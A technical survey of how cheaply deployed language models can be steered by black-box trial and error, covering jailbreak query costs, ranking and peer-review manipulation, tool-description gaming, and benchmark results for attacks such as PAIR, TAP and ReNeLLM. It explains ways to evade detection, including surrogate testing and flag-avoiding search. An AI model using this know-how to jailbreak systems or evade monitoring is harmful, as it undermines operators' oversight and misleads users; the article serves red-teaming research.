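# How cheaply deployed AI models can be steered by black-box trial and error

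## What black-box trial and error is and how its cost is counted

In black-box trial and error, a person sends an AI model some text, reads the response, then alters the text and sends it again until the model responds the way they want. "Black-box" means that the person can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or its internal states. Most users of commercial chatbots have only this access. The target model is the model whose behaviour the person wants to change.

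Researchers have studied the method with four aims: getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, raising a product's position in an AI recommendation list, raising the score an AI reviewer gives a paper, and getting an AI agent (a model that acts by calling other software) to choose one's own tool. The procedure is much the same in all four, but the information gained from each try and the definition of success differ considerably, so query counts alone compare poorly across aims.

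### The loop

Suppose a shop sells a kettle online, and a shopping assistant built on a large language model answers customers' questions with a ranked list of ten kettles. The shop asks the assistant for a quiet kettle and finds its own ranked seventh. It moves the noise level from the bottom of the description to the first line and asks again. The kettle rises to fifth, so the shop keeps the change. Next, the shop adds a paragraph on the firm's history, but removes it when the kettle drops to sixth. After a dozen rounds, the kettle may rank well above seventh, though nobody at the shop knows why the new text ranks higher.

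A single ranking is unreliable because a language model may rank the same ten kettles differently when their descriptions appear in a different order. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to manipulate such rankings, therefore shuffles each list into ten random orders and takes the median position, so a single trial can take ten responses. The best of many noisy scores also overstates how well the winning text works, because part of its lead is luck, so a careful experimenter scores the final text again, using new responses.

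The loop can run without a person, because a second language model can read the results so far and propose the next version. Researchers call it the attacker model, even when the task is harmless. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research group FAR.AI, separates dynamic methods, which query the target repeatedly and adapt to its responses, from static ones, which send a text fixed in advance. Trying static texts one after another until one succeeds is still trial and error, even though no result affects what is tried next.

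### Four aims and what each trial reveals

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The person running the trials is a user of the model, or a tester whom the developer has asked to find the holes first. The feedback is thin: a refusal or an answer, occasionally half an answer. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give the usual definition of success in exact form. Each forbidden request *i* gets a budget of at most *B* responses from the target, and a judge model gives response *b* the mark $G_{i,b}$, which is 1 if the response fulfils the request and 0 if it does not. The result for that request is

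$$s_i(B) = \max_{1 \le b \le B} G_{i,b}$$

and the success rate at budget *B* is the average of $s_i(B)$ over all the requests. One success anywhere in the *B* tries is enough, and the search stops there.

A universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests, is harder to find. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) requires it to turn any question into an input that draws the same answer an unrestricted model would give. Timm and colleagues use a looser standard, requiring it to work on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one area of misuse, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

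The kettle seller is attempting generative engine optimization, which means editing one's own content so that AI search and recommendation systems show it more prominently. The feedback here is a rank. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a version of the loop in which the experimenter can observe only the ranking. Nimase and colleagues measure success as $(r_b - r_a)/(L-1)$, where $r_b$ and $r_a$ are the product's rank before and after the edit and *L* is the length of the list, so a move from last place to first scores 1. A real seller also cannot know what future customers will ask. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by scoring a way of rewriting by its average effect over 2,000 shopping queries withheld from the rewriter.

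With AI reviewers, a paper's author runs the trials and gets richer feedback, usually a score out of ten with a written review. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reword only the abstract and use the average score to guide their edits. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, also have a helper model read the reviews and choose its next edits based on the complaints in them. Li and colleagues sample eight reviews before the edits and eight after, and their stricter test requires a statistically significant rise in the average score. Yang and colleagues require a rise of at least one point. The two success rates therefore do not measure quite the same thing, since a reliable gain of half a point would pass the first test and fail the second.

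The last aim concerns tools, meaning outside services such as a weather lookup that an agent can call. The agent chooses among them largely by reading their names and descriptions, and the tool's maker writes both. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, assume a maker who receives usage statistics from the marketplace and a sample of users' queries. The number to push up is the selection rate, the share of suitable requests for which the agent picks the tool:

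$$S = \frac{\text{requests for which the agent picks the tool}}{\text{all suitable requests}}$$

Sneh and colleagues count any rise in *S*, however small, as a successful attack, so the size of the rise is more informative than whether an attack succeeded.

Comparing this formula with the jailbreak formula shows the main difference between the aims. A jailbreaker's result is the maximum over all tries, so one success is enough even after ninety-nine refusals. A tool maker also keeps the best of several drafts, but each draft's score is an average over many users' requests, so a description that wins once and loses ninety-nine times is useless. The same applies to sellers and to anyone after a universal jailbreak, who has to show that one text works across many requests. An author needs to please only the reviewer who handles the paper, but cannot choose which of that reviewer's possible scores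 will count.

### Querying the target and editing what it will read

The aims also differ in how the text reaches the target. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes query access, the ability to submit inputs to a model, from resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that a model will take in later. A jailbreaker uses query access, so every failed attempt goes to the target under some account, and the company that runs the target can record it. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) bases a metric on the fact that each further call gives the deployed system another chance to detect the attack and intervene.

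Sellers, authors and tool makers work through resource control, which means they change a text that the target model reads later, when a customer or an editor asks it a question. They can test drafts on a surrogate model, one that stands in for the target, so the target never has to see the failed drafts. Bagga and colleagues point out that the core of a shopping assistant is a language model that sellers can query themselves, and they treat such a model with a ranking prompt as a simplified but faithful stand-in for the assistant. An author can do the same with any model that writes reviews. Whether testing on a surrogate helps depends on transfer, the degree to which text tuned on one model also works on another.

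A second way to learn without querying the target is to observe the results of other people's queries. A marketplace that tells tool makers how often agents called their tools gives them the results of trials that users ran and paid for during their own work. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata*, a guidance page for developers whose tools plug into ChatGPT, recommends checking such figures weekly.

These two situations overlap. A jailbreaker can also practise on a surrogate, and a seller can question the live assistant as any shopper would; the black-box search in Nimase and colleagues' benchmark queries the deployed ranker. But a jailbreaker must eventually send the forbidden request to the target, where its content can expose the attempt, while a seller's test query looks like an ordinary shopping question, such as one about kettles. The target's operator may see all of a jailbreaker's failed attempts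 but only one finished description from a seller. Monitoring and rate limits (caps on how many requests an account may make in a given time) act on queries to the target, so they affect the two situations very differently.

### Cost units and a formula

The basic unit is the target call, which is one response generated by the target model. He and colleagues count each response separately, even when a single batched request returns several. They put this unit first for three reasons. Every black-box method needs target calls, whereas only some use an attacker model. Outsiders can count target calls, but they can't count the computing power a closed model uses. Target calls are also scarce in practice, because providers set quotas and may restrict or suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. Counting conventions vary slightly. Menon and Cheng leave out the first call, so they would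 count a success on the twentieth try as 19 calls, while He and colleagues would count it as 20.

An attacker call is one response from the helper model that proposes the next attempt. It costs money, but the target's operator has no record of it unless the same company runs both models. The price of either kind of call varies because providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), with separate rates for input and output. Submitting a ten-page paper for review therefore costs far more than asking an agent about the weather.

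Trial and error also takes human hours, to devise a method and sometimes to run it, and it can get accounts banned. A flag is a mark that a filter or monitor puts on a suspicious request, and enough flags may lead to a ban. Clymer and colleagues convert lost accounts into time. In the evaluation they propose, testers keep their accounts, but each time the system would have banned one, it notifies the tester and adds a penalty to their recorded hours. A separate team determines the penalty by finding out how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

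Put together, the expected cost of reaching an aim is roughly

$$C = n_T\,p_T + n_A\,p_A + E[L] + D$$

where $n_T$ and $n_A$ are the numbers of target calls and attacker calls, $p_T$ and $p_A$ their average prices, $E[L]$ the expected loss from flags and *D* the one-off cost of developing the method. The second term can also take in the other models that the experimenter runs on their own side, such as a judge or a surrogate. The expected loss is the number of flags, times the chance that a flag costs an account, times the price in money and hours of replacing one.

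The tool experiments show that the first two terms can differ greatly. Sneh and colleagues run ten rounds, and in each round they test one description on 100 queries and then ask the attacker model for the next. That makes 1,000 target calls and ten attacker calls. Li and colleagues try four rewordings of an abstract in each of five rounds and collect six reviews of each, for a total of 20 rewordings and 120 reviews. If the author rehearses on a surrogate, those 120 reviews cost the same money, but the only target calls are the ones the journal itself makes.

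For universal jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues break the first term down further into the price of one attempt, the number of candidate texts tried before one succeeds, and the number of attempts made with each candidate. The last factor depends on how the attacker tests candidates. The attacker they model first tries each candidate on eight requests in a given area and drops it if fewer than half succeed, so a rejected candidate uses only eight calls. Candidates that pass are tested on the hundred or so further requests needed to confirm that they are reliable.

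*D* is easy to forget, but it can exceed all the other costs combined. Suppose a target call costs one cent, an attacker call costs five cents, and the two days spent writing the program cost $800. One run of 1,000 target calls and ten attacker calls then costs $10.50 in calls and $810.50 in all. If the same program is used for one run on each of a hundred tools, it adds only $8 to each run. Timm and colleagues leave *D* out because their estimates assume an attacker who already has the researchers' software. They therefore offer the figures as a guide to which models are harder to break, not as what an outsider would pay.

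A total in dollars also hides differences between resources. He et al. object to single totals (their example is a total in units of computation) because the resources are not interchangeable. A person with plenty of money but only one account is still short of target calls, whatever each call costs. Menon and Cheng try to account for the risk of detection in the score by taking up to a fifth off the credit for a successful jailbreak as the number of additional calls approaches the limit. But they chose the size of that discount without deriving it from how often any real monitor catches anyone. It seems safer to report the separate counts alongside the total.

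### Where ordinary editing ends

Much of this activity is within the rules, and some of it is official advice. OpenAI tells tool developers to treat names and descriptions "like product copy", assemble a set of test prompts, change one field at a time, rerun the prompts and keep a log. Sneh and colleagues compare their own attack to A/B testing, the common commercial practice of showing two versions and keeping the one that does better, and the two procedures are nearly identical.

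OpenAI distinguishes them by the resulting wording. Its *Plugin guidelines* require accurate descriptions and forbid text meant to make the model select one plugin's tools over another's. They list "pick_me" and "best" among the kinds of tool name to avoid. These rules prohibit a description that orders the agent to use the tool. It is less clear how they apply to a fully accurate description whose phrasing was chosen through a thousand trials.

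The same problem is sharper in peer review. Yang and colleagues change only a paper's presentation, leaving its methods, data and results alone. They say such edits are legitimate and visible and break no current conference policy, yet they call the procedure an attack. They object to the AI reviewer's behavior, because its scores should not rise systematically when the science is unchanged. Li and colleagues come closer to a test of the edit itself. They count a rewording as manipulation if it raises the AI's score while expert human reviewers would judge the paper's merit to be the same. By that standard the kettle shop did nothing wrong when it moved the noise level to the first line, because a customer who wants a quiet kettle is better off for it. The test is hard to apply at scale because it requires asking experts, and people who agree on it may still disagree about a given sentence.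 Bagga and colleagues require rewritten listings to stay factual and treat rewriting as a practice that can improve content. Nimase and colleagues label fixed styles of rewriting "white-hat", yet they run those rewrites through the same detector as the adversarial ones. The detector checks whether a text is meant to influence a ranking system or to inform a buyer, though a good product description may well do both.

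## What theory says about the number of queries needed

The number of target calls is the hardest term in the cost formula to know in advance because it depends on how much a person learns from each failed attempt. If they learn nothing, they can succeed only by chance, and elementary probability gives the expected number of calls. Adapting each attempt to the last response may take far fewer calls, and information theory gives a lower bound on that number.

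### Repeated sampling

Suppose each try at a forbidden request succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier tries. All *N* tries fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each try independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 tries and 95% in 300. Conversely, after 300 refusals in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 1%, and an attacker with a few thousand tries may still get through.

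In best-of-N sampling, an attacker tries a request repeatedly, usually with small random changes each time, and keeps any success. For a single request, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of tries, but the average over many requests falls more slowly if some are much harder than others. Suppose half the requests succeed on 10% of tries and the other half on 0.1%. Then 100 tries succeed on nearly all of the easy half and about a tenth of the hard half, or 55% of requests in total, and 1,000 tries raise the total only to 82%. If every request instead had the average success rate of about 5% per try, 100 tries would succeed on 99% of them.

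Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this flattening produces a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in tries cuts the shortfall by the same factor. They measured the shortfall as the negative logarithm of the average success rate. Under mild conditions, it falls as $N^{-b}$, where *N* is the number of tries, if and only if the density of requests with a single-try success rate near *p* behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ as *p* approaches zero, which means there have to be enough nearly impossible requests. Data from earlier attacks on 159 requests fit this account. The shortfall followed a power law for versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, but not for a small Llama 3 model, on which attacks succeeded for every request within the budget, so it lacked the nearly impossible requests a power law needs.

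Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the idea into a forecasting method. They assume that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They then prove that for large *N* the share of requests still unbroken is approximately

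$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. If α is 0.4, ten times as many tries remove about 60% of the remaining failures, so a success rate of 80% at 100 tries becomes 92% at 1,000. In tests with three attack methods and two target models, 100 tries per request predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A naive forecast missed by 12.04 points, since it treats a request with no success in 100 tries as one that will never succeed.

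In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the supply of very hard requests thins out faster than any power law allows, so the exponent keeps rising with *N*. The exponent did rise in runs of up to 10,000 tries on 400 requests, from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 after some hundreds of tries. Eventually only the hardest request in the set was left, and the curve turned exponential, as it must for one request. Biroli's model also predicted the results of the long runs better than the Beta model did. This doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem, which applies only if the tail has a certain shape. But Biroli used open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a black-box user cannot do. A tenfold extrapolation seems reasonable on this evidence. A hundredfold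 one depends on requests so hard that the initial measurement may have caught no successes on them. Feng and colleagues also warn that a different set of requests may need a different fit.

There is also a guarantee of a more abstract kind. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, compare an attacker who samples *N* texts from a helper model with an ideal prompter, and bound the gap between them by

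$$\frac{KL}{N-1}$$

where *KL* measures how far the ideal prompter's choice of texts differs from the helper's. The gap shrinks as *N* grows, but the formula is no guide to the number of calls. If the helper writes the one working text once in a million draws, *KL* is about 13.8, and at *N* = 101 the bound is below 0.14. Yet 101 draws would almost certainly miss that text, so the bound cannot refer to a gap in success rate.

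### The information bound

Repeated sampling discards everything in a failed response except the fact that it failed. In a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, asked how much an attacker could save by using the rest. They write *T* for the unknown property that the attacker wants to learn and *Z* for whatever the service shows in reply. The mutual information *I(Z;T)* is the average amount by which seeing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *T*. Its unit is the bit, and a reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries one. To bring the chance of error down to ε, an attacker needs at least

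$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. An error of 1% takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. At one bit per answer that means at least 7 queries, and at 0.01 bit per answer about 660. Extra accuracy is cheap by comparison: an error of 0.1% takes about 10 bits, so the counts rise only to 10 and 1,000.

If no single answer can carry more than *I* bits about *T*, whatever the query, then *N* answers carry at most *N* × *I* bits. Fano's inequality then links the error rate to the information still missing. But the simple formula follows only if *T* has many possible values, as a hidden password does. At a 1% error rate, it must have about 210 or more. If *T* has only two equally likely values, one error-free yes-or-no answer can identify it, although the formula gives a minimum of seven queries. Kaneko and Baldwin state the bound for targets of every kind and treat a jailbreak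 as two-valued (success or failure). For jailbreaks, the formula is therefore better read as a rule about how query counts scale than as a strict minimum.

It worked well as a scaling rule in the paper's experiments, which covered seven models, including gpt-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. The attacks had three goals: extracting a developer's hidden instructions, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. When the attacker saw only the text of the answers, success took about 1,000 queries. Exposing token probabilities, the likelihoods that the model assigns to pieces of text, cut this to about 100, and exposing the model's written reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

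For adaptive methods, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. Blind paraphrasing showed no such relation, as expected, because it ignores what leaks. Kaneko and Baldwin stopped every run at 2,000 queries, so the results give little evidence about harder targets. The leakage figures are also estimates from a trained network. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both researchers work, notes that real services have guardrails and side-channels that the theoretical model does not capture.

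A lower bound also does not show that an efficient search exists. Kaneko and Baldwin prove that the sequential probability ratio test comes close to their bound. The test updates the odds between two hypotheses after each answer and stops once the odds favor one strongly enough. It decides whether a yes-or-no property holds, but it does not find a text that works. An attacker may be sure that a working text exists among trillions and still not know which queries would narrow the search. Beetham and colleagues point out that generating the ideal attack text is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

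Both the bound and the sampling formula also assume that the target stays the same. In practice, a provider may update the model or add a filter halfway through a search, and a seller's rivals may rewrite their own listings. Some of what the attacker has learned is then out of date.

How much an answer reveals depends partly on the question, which matters because many services return only text. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that models are bad at rating a single input on a numerical scale. One model's ratings clustered at 0, 5 and 95, so small improvements did not show up. Models were much better at comparing two inputs and picking the one closer to a stated goal. A comparison gives at most one bit of information, but an experimenter can use it to decide whether to keep the latest change. Attacks that repeated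 such comparisons took between 5 and 450 queries on average, across image recognition, jailbreaks and malicious instructions planted in documents.

Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models tend to be better at making comparisons, which makes them easier to attack this way. The image results only partly support this. The success rate rose with model size, from 5% to 47%, across three Qwen models, but among three Claude models the method worked best on Haiku, the smallest type.

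### Noise and lucky winners

Luck distorts any search for the text with the best average score, such as a tool maker's. Suppose an agent picks a tool for 20% of suitable requests. A test on 100 requests has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points, so readings of 16% and 24% are both unremarkable. Now suppose the maker tests ten rewrites, each on its own 100 requests, and none of them makes any difference. According to a table from the University of Washington, the largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. That is about 6 points here, so the best rewrite will read about 26%. On fresh requests it will average 20% again.

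The *ToolTweak* runs described earlier were the same size, and a search of that size typically shows an apparent gain of about six points even when nothing has improved. With 1,600 requests per test, the standard error falls to one point and the best of ten scores about 21.5%, but the search takes sixteen times as many calls. Searching with small tests and then running one large fresh test of the winner usually takes fewer calls.

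*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores higher. When every round reused the same 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. In a companion set of runs, at most 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements, so bad versions had many chances to pass as good ones. The stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried did not improve the outcome of whole runs.

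Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the exaggeration on average, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The tasks were classifying questions and customer messages and solving school mathematics problems. The sizes of the exaggeration and the error may differ for product rankings or tool choice, but the statistical cause is the same. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, likewise recommend using separate items to choose a winner and to report how good it is.

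Jailbreak counts have a related error because the judge model that marks the responses makes mistakes. If it wrongly marks 1% of refusals as successes, 100 refusals will produce at least one false success 63% of the time, by the same formula as before. The measured success rate therefore depends more on the judge when an experiment allows more tries. In a blind human audit for Biroli's study, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful verdicts on one model, compared with 79% for a second, stricter judge.

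### When some answers cost more than others

The counts so far treat all queries alike, but a query that draws a flag may cost far more than one that passes unnoticed. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2026), in *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, study searches in which some answers trigger review or penalties. A 2025 preprint of the work, *Rewriting the Budget*, gives the total cost as

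$$C = c^{*} N_{\text{flagged}} + N_{\text{other}}$$

where an ordinary query costs 1 and a flagged query costs $c^{*}$.

The paper's example is a person trying to get a forbidden image past a social network's filter by altering it slightly. According to the paper, X allows 2,400 posts a day but suspends an account after five to ten violations. Standard search methods draw a flag on about half their queries, so an account suspended after ten flags would last about 20 posts. Earlier methods designed only to avoid flags make too many queries instead, and can make a million unflagged ones for every 100 flagged. Those 100 flags would use up ten accounts, but posting a million queries in one day would take about 400 accounts because of the posting limit.

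Salmani and colleagues therefore change which points the search tests. The standard method starts with the forbidden image and a heavily altered version that passes the filter, tests the point halfway between them, and keeps halving the interval. Their method tests a point closer to the passing version, at a fraction $1/(c^{*}+1)$ of the distance, where $c^{*}$ is the cost of a flagged query relative to an ordinary one. If a flag costs nine times as much as an ordinary query, the first test is a tenth of the way from the passing version to the forbidden image. When the filter's boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, that test is flagged one time in ten and costs as much as 1.8 ordinary queries on average, compared with 5 for a test at the midpoint. It yields only about 0.47 bit of information, compared with 1 bit at the midpoint, but the cost per bit still falls from 5 to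 about 3.8. When a flag cost 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query, the halving method cost about 2.5 times as much as theirs.

In tests on image classifiers, the framework lowered total query cost and, in some settings, reduced the size of the alteration by up to 40%. It was not tested on language models. The cost formula applies equally well to text, but the search method does not transfer directly, because two sentences have no halfway point as two images do. Attackers probably have the same incentive with text, where a high cost per flag favors many cautious queries that each reveal little. A provider that makes flags costlier should therefore expect longer searches with fewer flagged queries.

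## Laboratory tests of jailbreaking under equal query budgets

### From twenty queries to equal budgets

In 2023, a leading automated jailbreak needed the target's weights and about 256,000 queries for each forbidden request. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which needed only black-box access and used an attacker model to do the trial and error. On Vicuna, a small open model, PAIR found a jailbreak in 34 seconds on average, for less than three cents.

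The paper averages query counts over successful searches only, which leaves out the requests where PAIR stopped after 90 calls without success. On GPT-4, PAIR succeeded for 48% of requests, with an average of 23.7 calls per success. If every failure used all 90 calls, the average request took about 58 calls, and the experiment used about 121 calls per jailbreak found. On Llama 2, where PAIR succeeded for 4% of requests, the same calculation gives about 2,200 calls per jailbreak. On two early versions of Claude, PAIR succeeded for 3% and 0% of requests.

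Later papers set their own budgets, but readers still compared the resulting percentages. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method's score was based on the best of 392 responses per request, and the second's on a single response. With 392 responses, a request that has a 1% chance of success per response succeeds at least once 98% of the time. They also sent undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier benchmark had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, though with a different judge.

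Budgets can also decide which of two methods looks better. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a method allowed up to 25 responses per request with one allowed a single response, and the first led by 64% to 32%. When each was allowed at most five, the first trailed by 16% to 66%. The change also cut the first method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole swing. Some newer comparisons fix the budget from the start. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, gives all attacks of the same type the same number of calls to the target model, citing the price of calls and the risk that repeated suspicious queries will be detected.

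### Eleven attacks with up to 100 calls

The fullest test of this kind is the Fair-ASR study of August 2026, in which He and colleagues tested 11 attacks with 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each attack could call the target model at most 100 times per request, counting refusals, blocked responses and the warm-up calls that some methods use for learning. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o. Three attacks were sets of five or eight fixed templates, one was repeated sampling with small random changes, and seven used an attacker model, which was the same small open model in each case.

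Across the five targets, the eight methods that could use all 100 calls had average success rates from 28% to 99%. They averaged from 80 down to 4 calls to the target per request, counting each failure as 100. ReNeLLM, which has an attacker model rewrite the request, did best, succeeding on 98.7% of requests with an average of 3.9 calls. Repeated sampling, which uses no attacker model, came second at 81.3% and 42.5 calls. PAIR, the method from the "twenty queries" paper, reached 60.8% and averaged 47.8 calls.

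Two of the three template sets reached 88.5% and 90.7% with no more than eight calls, better than most of the automated searches. The third reached 24.1%. People wrote all three sets by hand, and that labour is part of the development cost *D*, which the number of calls doesn't include.

He and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a second collection. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over the same five targets. TAP, in the third column, is a tree search that generates several candidate prompts from each promising one and drops the weak branches.

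| Target calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Repeated sampling | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 83.8 | 36.4 | 27.2 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 92.4 | 45.2 | 38.4 | 36.8 |
| 30 | 97.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 43.0 |
| 100 | 99.4 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 54.4 |

Tree search outperformed repeated sampling at up to 10 calls, tied with it at 30 and trailed it at 100. The same thing happened with the 200 HarmBench requests on the smaller Llama model. At 5 calls, tree search succeeded on 60.5% of the requests and repeated sampling on 43.5%, a difference of 34 requests. At 100 calls, tree search succeeded on 91.5% and repeated sampling on 96.0%, a difference of nine requests, which chance could explain.

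The final ranking of methods also depends on the target. After 100 calls per HarmBench request, repeated sampling led tree search 71.0% to 22.5% on the larger gpt-oss model but trailed it 54.5% to 85.0% on GPT-4o. He and colleagues suspect that the gpt-oss models' highly uniform refusals hampered another method, which picks its next strategy based on the target's responses. That would fit the information bound discussed earlier, since identical refusals give a search little information, while repeated sampling is unaffected because it doesn't use them.

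When He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times for two of the targets, the curves kept their broad shapes, but some methods' ranges overlapped at certain budgets. The resampling reused the original responses, so it doesn't measure how much results would vary if the attacks were run again. Using a different small model as the attacker raised the weakest method's average on HarmBench from 27.7% to 49.0%, while the other six methods' averages changed by at most about five points.

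### Target calls against attacker calls

ReNeLLM makes few calls to the target but many to its attacker model, because it checks each rewrite with its own filter before sending it to the target. A rewrite that fails goes back to the attacker model, up to ten times. To reach 60% success on the smaller Llama model, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call per request and used 17.5 attacker calls on average, while PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and used 7.1 attacker calls. For 90% success, ReNeLLM needed 4 target calls and 30 attacker calls, while a third method, Rainbow Teaming, needed 82 target calls and 20 attacker calls. No method used the fewest calls of both kinds at every level of success.

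Which method is cheaper depends on the prices in the cost formula. The attacker model here has 7 billion parameters and can run on the experimenter's own hardware, where an extra call costs almost nothing. Someone who fears losing an account would readily make ten more attacker calls to avoid a dozen target calls. A tester with the developer's permission and no account at risk would only need to weigh money and time. The attacker-call figures leave out the calls to ReNeLLM's filter, so they understate what that method costs to run.

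### Newer models

GPT-4o and the Llama models date from 2024. He and colleagues also tested newer models, using the JailbreakBench requests and a smaller budget of 20 target calls. GPT-4o judged the responses, and only its top score counted as success. They also added their own method, which combines elements that use few resources from the earlier attacks. The success rates, in percent, were as follows:

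| Method | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combined method | 85 | 80 | 46 |
| TAP | 50 | 12 | 43 |
| ReNeLLM | 31 | 54 | 21 |
| Template set (8 calls) | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| Repeated sampling | 7 | 2 | 12 |

The combined method averaged 7.2 target calls per request on GPT-5, 7.5 on Gemini and 14.3 on Claude, with one attacker call for each. Across the three models, it succeeded on 19% of requests at the first call, 46% within five calls and 70% within twenty, so the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out.

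ReNeLLM, which was nearly perfect on the older targets, succeeded on between a fifth and just over half of the requests here. Developers may have trained their models against published attacks, or the newer models may be harder to fool in general. The second explanation alone doesn't fit well with the 85% and 80% in the top row. The combined method reached 57% on Claude after He and colleagues removed one component, so the figure for Claude isn't a ceiling either.

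Tests of models from late 2026 are scarce. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods, including PAIR and TAP, allowing 10 calls to the target model for each of 100 requests. Success rates ranged from 2% to 19% against Claude Haiku 5.5, from 22% to 66% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 39% to 78% against the older GPT-4.1-mini. The paper's own method had the highest success rate against each model. Its judge gives the attacker model separate scores for several qualities of a response instead of a single score. All three targets are the cheaper, lighter members of their families, so the results are limited evidence about the flagship models.

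OpenAI reports that its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate can't be compared with a success rate for a fixed number of tries without knowing how the failures are distributed across requests. If the same 8.5% of requests succeeded every time, 20 tries at each request would still succeed for only 8.5% of them, but if every request had an 8.5% chance of succeeding on each try, 20 tries would succeed for 83%.

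Jailbreaks succeed much less often in tests with fixed attacks and no second attempt. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then as known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. It rose by 3.3 points for the larger gpt-oss model and fell for three other large models. In the Fair-ASR study, ReNeLLM broke the same gpt-oss model on 97% of requests within 100 calls. The two studies used different requests, attacks and judges, so persistence may not explain the whole gap. Still, a small rise in a one-try test is poor evidence of how well a model would resist someone who can keep trying.

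### Counting computation instead

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that counting calls treats every step as if it took the same amount of computation. They instead count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. A model with *N* parameters uses about 2*NL* of them to process *L* tokens, so a target with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 3.5 trillion for a 250-token response. Each step of an attack adds the operations used by the target, the judge and any attacker model. They plot the share of requests broken against the average running total to get a risk-compute curve, which they summarize mainly by the total at which an attack has broken half the requests.

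The tests covered ten small open models and allowed up to ten steps per request. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a template attack reached the halfway mark after 23 trillion operations and PAIR after 39 trillion. A method that uses the model's weights took 400 trillion, because each of its steps evaluates 128 candidate texts. This 17-fold difference between the attacks that used the least and most computation disappears when they are compared by number of steps.

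By the same measure, the effort the template attack needed against a Qwen model with extra safety training varied about fivefold across kinds of harm, with hacking needing the least and harassment the most. The training cut PAIR's success rate within ten steps from 98% to 75%, but the template attack's only from 86% to 83%.

However, an attack can take more total computation even when the model is hardly more resistant, because larger models use more operations for every response, whether they refuse or comply. The template attack needed 2.8 times as much computation to reach the halfway mark on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as on one with half a billion, but its success rate after ten steps fell only from 99% to 94%.

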